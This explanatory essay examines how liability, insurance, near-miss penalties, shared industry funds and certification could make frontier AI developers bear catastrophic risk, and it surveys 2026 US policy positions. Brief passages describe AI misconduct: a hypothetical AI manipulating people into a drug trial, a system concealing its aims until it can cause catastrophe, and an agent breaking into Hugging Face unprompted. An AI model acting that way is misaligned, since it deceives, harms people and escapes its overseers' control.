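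An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams blames limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The rule depends on someone being able to insure or compensate for the harm a company does, and nobody can compensate for a catastrophe on this scale. The article proposes that executives and directors who approve a model without due care should be personally liable, with no insurance to cover them. Their fortunes would cover very little of $5 trillion. The threat might still change their decisions, because personal ruin would hurt a director more than the company's failure would hurt a shareholder with a diversified portfolio.

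Liability gives a company no additional reason to avoid a disaster that would cause human extinction or stop the legal system from working, because no court could make the company pay damages afterwards.

### When the developer doesn't expect any harm

A company that could pay for all the harm it causes may still spend too little on safety if it underestimates the danger. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) model a developer whose product can harm people who don't use it. The developer can try the product on a limited number of users before deciding whether to release it to everyone. Its choices are best for society if the government later charges it for all the harm others suffer and it estimates the danger as society does.

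A developer that is more optimistic than society about the risk expects to pay less in damages, so it releases products that society would want it to withhold. Suppose a release is worth $20 billion, all of it profit for the developer. Society sees a 5% chance of $1 trillion in harm, an expected loss of $50 billion. The developer sees a 1% chance, an expected loss of $10 billion. It releases the product because it expects to gain $10 billion overall, although society expects to be $30 billion worse off. A developer certain that its product was harmless would ignore the threat of damages altogether.

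Charging the developer in advance, based on the government's estimate, would stop that release. But in the model, the charge would have to vary with the developer's own beliefs to also produce the right amount of testing, partly because optimistic developers overvalue what they will gain from a test and so run it on too many people. The government can't observe those beliefs, and developers could lower the charge by pretending to be worried. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer a regulator that limits the size of the test and then uses the results to approve or withdraw the product.

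Their conclusion depends on society's estimate being the right standard. A developer might know its product better than the regulator does, in which case an approval system would block some useful releases. Not every developer is an optimist, either. Common Dreams reports that Dario Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. But someone can believe AI is dangerous in general and still be too confident about his own company's next model.

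### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would help with both problems, because insurers charge for risk in advance, based on their own estimate of it. An insurer that estimated a 1% chance each year of paying out $20 billion would charge at least $200 million a year, however safe the developer thought its model was. It could also offer a discount for better security, which would reward the developer immediately for reducing the risk.

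Weil proposes that regulators base the required insurance cover on the most harm a system is likely to do, though he concedes that this needs better methods of testing models. Insurers would need these methods too, because they have no long record of AI disasters from which to calculate premiums.

Insurers' capital also limits what they can pay. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion between them and need it for hurricanes and earthquakes as well, so a $5 trillion policy is impossible. Cover of $20 billion might be achievable in time. It would pay for serious accidents, but not for one as costly as Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage.

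At the start of 2026, insurers were moving to limit their cover for AI. In January, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, had drafted a broader exclusion. Businesses could still buy some specialised policies, including cover from Munich Re for AI systems that perform worse than promised and cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from chatbot errors. These policies cover ordinary business losses, such as those from a chatbot misquoting a price, but not catastrophes such as the failure of a city's power grid.

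Frontier developers had little insurance for their own models. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk, which is 0.006% of $5 trillion. One of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower.

A law requiring insurance that nobody would sell would in effect ban new models. Some advocates would welcome a ban, but a legislature should choose it openly. A less drastic rule would let developers set aside their own money instead. If a company had to keep $20 billion in a trust to release its models, and could earn 5 percentage points more by investing the money elsewhere, it would forgo $1 billion a year. Unlike an insurance premium, that cost wouldn't fall when the company became more careful, unless the regulator reduced the deposit.

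### Punishing near misses

Weil proposes making companies pay for harms too large to insure when they narrowly avoid causing them. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, can't find enough volunteers honestly and manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would compensate them. Weil would add punitive damages because the incident revealed a greater danger: a more capable system with the same tendency to deceive might have waited for a chance to do something far worse.

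In the earlier example, the company has a 1% chance of catastrophe and ignores $42 billion of the expected harm. If near misses are ten times as common as catastrophes, the company has a 10% chance of a near miss, and a court would have to award $420 billion to make up the difference. If they are 1,000 times as common, the company should expect ten near misses, and $4.2 billion for each would be enough. If they are only as common as catastrophes, the award would have to be $4.2 trillion, which the company couldn't pay.

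Even in the favourable case, punitive damages could not reflect the full loss from extinction. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe and at most $800 billion to collect from each, punitive damages could reflect a loss of up to $800 trillion, less than a quarter of the value of those lives.

Courts would also struggle to estimate how bad a near miss could have been. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. An award of $420 billion for a near miss that caused $100 million in harm would be 4,200 times the ordinary damages, so courts might not uphold Weil's proposal in full even if Congress passed it.

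The break-ins of 2026 suggest that warning shots occur. But large penalties would give developers a strong reason to conceal them, so the proposal also needs to require developers to report incidents and penalise them for hiding any. An AI system clever enough to behave well until it could succeed in causing a catastrophe might give no warning. Weil says that if near misses prove unlikely, governments may have to approve models before release, as they do medicines.

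### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the rest of the industry pay any damages the responsible company cannot. The idea comes from the US state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. A formula would set each developer's share according to its riskiness, using measures such as computing power, model size and revenue.

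Suppose that six developers are worth $5 trillion in total, including the one worth $800 billion. Together, they would now take into account the whole $50 billion of expected harm, but the company that creates the danger would still take into account only $8 billion. The other $42 billion would fall on its five rivals, so the scheme would make that company safer only if those rivals can influence it.

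Friedman expects AI companies to try to reduce the risk together. They could share tools for controlling AI systems, agree on outside audits, or form a mutual insurer that charged careless members more, as many large American law firms have done. The law might need to exempt them from antitrust rules. The American nuclear industry offers some evidence that such cooperation can work. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners set up a body to inspect one another's plants, because another accident anywhere could have ruined them all.

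AI developers have more reason than power companies to resist inspection by competitors, who might learn how to build a better model. The formula also has a weakness. Computing and revenue measure a company's size rather than how careful it is, so a large, cautious developer could owe more than a small, reckless one.

Companies could become less careful if they expected their rivals to help pay for the harm they cause. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make the responsible company spend everything it has before its rivals pay anything. But if that bankrupted the company, its researchers and models might go to less scrupulous organisations, so he also considers having the rivals lend it the money.

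A harder problem is that a catastrophe caused by one company's AI would probably frighten investors away from its rivals too. If the five rivals lost three-quarters of their combined $4.2 trillion in value, they couldn't pay much more than $1 trillion, even if they sold everything.

### The nuclear precedent

Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957, when it wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations and insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents. The original law combined private insurance with a government guarantee and a limit on damages. In 1975 Congress added shared payments by all reactor operators, which gradually replaced the guarantee. The scheme now has these layers:

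| Layer | Who pays | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The operator's insurers | $500 million per site |
| Shared payments after an accident | Every reactor operator, wherever the accident happened | $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No fixed sum |

The two industry layers total about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, though Congress has promised to consider how to compensate any remaining victims. Operators pay into the shared layer only after an accident, in yearly instalments, so they don't have to keep billions of dollars idle. They have never had to pay into it. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million, well within the private layer's limit.

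Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because nuclear operators don't pay to insure against the worst accidents, and the public bears that risk without being paid for it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was worth about $600,000 a year for each reactor, a small fraction of a reactor's revenue. Some academic estimates are many times higher. The estimates differ mainly because nobody knows how likely a very large accident is.

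A similar cap for AI could be worth far more. If six developers each owed up to $100 billion, they would cover $600 billion of a $5 trillion catastrophe. The public would bear the other $4.4 trillion, which is an expected loss of $44 billion if the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening.

Weil rejects the nuclear liability model for AI. He argues that a cap on liability makes sense for compensating victims, but not for making companies prevent the disaster. Nuclear operators also have to follow detailed safety rules that engineers know how to write, whereas nobody can yet write rules that would make frontier AI safe.

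Removing the liability cap wouldn't solve the problem. Japan put no limit on nuclear operators' liability, but the owner of the Fukushima plant couldn't pay for the 2011 disaster, so the Japanese state lent it money and took control. Price–Anderson is more useful as an example of how a government can settle in advance who pays first and how much each company owes, so that victims don't have to wait years for courts to decide.

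### A fund modelled on pollution clean-up laws

A clean-up fund would avoid the need to trace each injury to a particular model. *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) takes the idea from a Vermont law that charges fossil fuel companies for the damage climate change does to the state. The law covers companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases over about twenty years, and each must pay in proportion to its share of those emissions. Under an AI version, if AI contributed to a rise in cyberattacks, the developers of the leading models would pay some of what the public spent on recovery.

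Dividing the cost among AI companies would be much harder than under Vermont's law, which can divide it by tonnes emitted. Frazier suggests that the small number of leading developers would make this easier, but user numbers may be a poor guide to each company's share. A company with 100 million users who write emails may have contributed less to an attack than one with a few thousand who write software. Frazier expected companies to fight Vermont's law in court, and business groups and the federal government have since sued to block it.

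The Vermont law also collects money only after the damage. The federal Superfund, created in 1980 to clean up toxic waste, gets money from taxes on chemicals and oil as well as from polluters, so it can start work at a site before anyone has won a lawsuit. An AI fund financed in the same way would have money ready for an emergency. A legislature could let it pay for prevention too, which would make it much the same as a levy on the industry.

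### Protection for certified companies

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes giving developers less liability in return for more oversight. A developer could volunteer for inspection by a government-authorised private body. If the body certified that the developer met a higher standard of care, victims couldn't sue the developer for harm customers caused by misusing its models. Several such bodies would compete, and Ball includes safeguards to stop them from competing by being lenient.

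The bargain has an advantage over lawsuits because the safety work happens before any harm does. It could therefore restrain companies that are too optimistic to worry about damages or that could not pay them, but only if they volunteer.

Whether a developer would volunteer for certification depends on how much it would expect to pay in lawsuits without it. If it expected $500 million a year in claims over misuse and certification cost $200 million, it would sign up. If weak negligence law meant that it expected only $50 million in claims, it wouldn't. Strict liability would therefore make Ball's protection more valuable, and a legislature could combine the two by holding developers strictly liable unless they had a certificate.

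The protection would still move some costs onto victims. If a terrorist used a certified model to design a virus, the families of the dead couldn't recover anything from the model's developer, and the terrorist would probably have little money. The protection shouldn't cover an AI agent that broke into a company without any customer telling it to, as happened at Hugging Face. Many cases would fall between these two, where a customer gives a vague instruction and the agent chooses a harmful way to carry it out.

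### The government's position in autumn 2026

The Trump administration has refused to give developers any such protection. According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that the best guarantee of safety was for AI's creators to be liable for what they build. He said the companies were asking for an exemption. OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI fits that description. Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies, which sounds more like relief from antitrust law than protection from victims' lawsuits. The rivals in Friedman's scheme might need such antitrust relief.

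A week later, Bessent said on television that a company that saw a 10% chance of an extinction-level event couldn't also ask the government to remove its liability (Pringle, 2026, *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff*). He is right as a matter of fairness, but refusing a waiver does nothing to prevent extinction, because nobody could be made to pay damages afterwards.

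Trump claims that the government already has "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies, and has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand (Eastland, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). On 9 October his Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. Its head, Jay Clayton, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). The task force must make its recommendations by early February 2027.

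Legal experts told Eastland that cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak, and that there are few precedents for how careful a developer must be or how to divide blame between developer and user. Courts will soon have to decide these questions. The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* describes a California non-profit's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, Florida's request that a court stop the company from developing new models without approved safeguards, and investigations by California and the Federal Trade Commission. Florida's request could do more for safety than a claim for damages, because it would take effect before the next accident.

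Members of Congress from both parties want clearer rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, published a draft bill in March that would allow both negligence and strict liability claims against developers (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published one in October that would make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third-party suits matter for catastrophes because most of the victims wouldn't be the developer's customers. A New Jersey bill would impose strict liability on chatbot companies, but only for injuries to users (Landes, *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*).

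Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that another Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. A duty of care usually means liability for carelessness, so the override could weaken victims' claims in states with stricter rules. But the draft would also let the government block unsafe models, which courts cannot do by awarding damages.

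States may act sooner than Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. An attorney general can sue a developer under existing consumer protection law before any of these bills pass.
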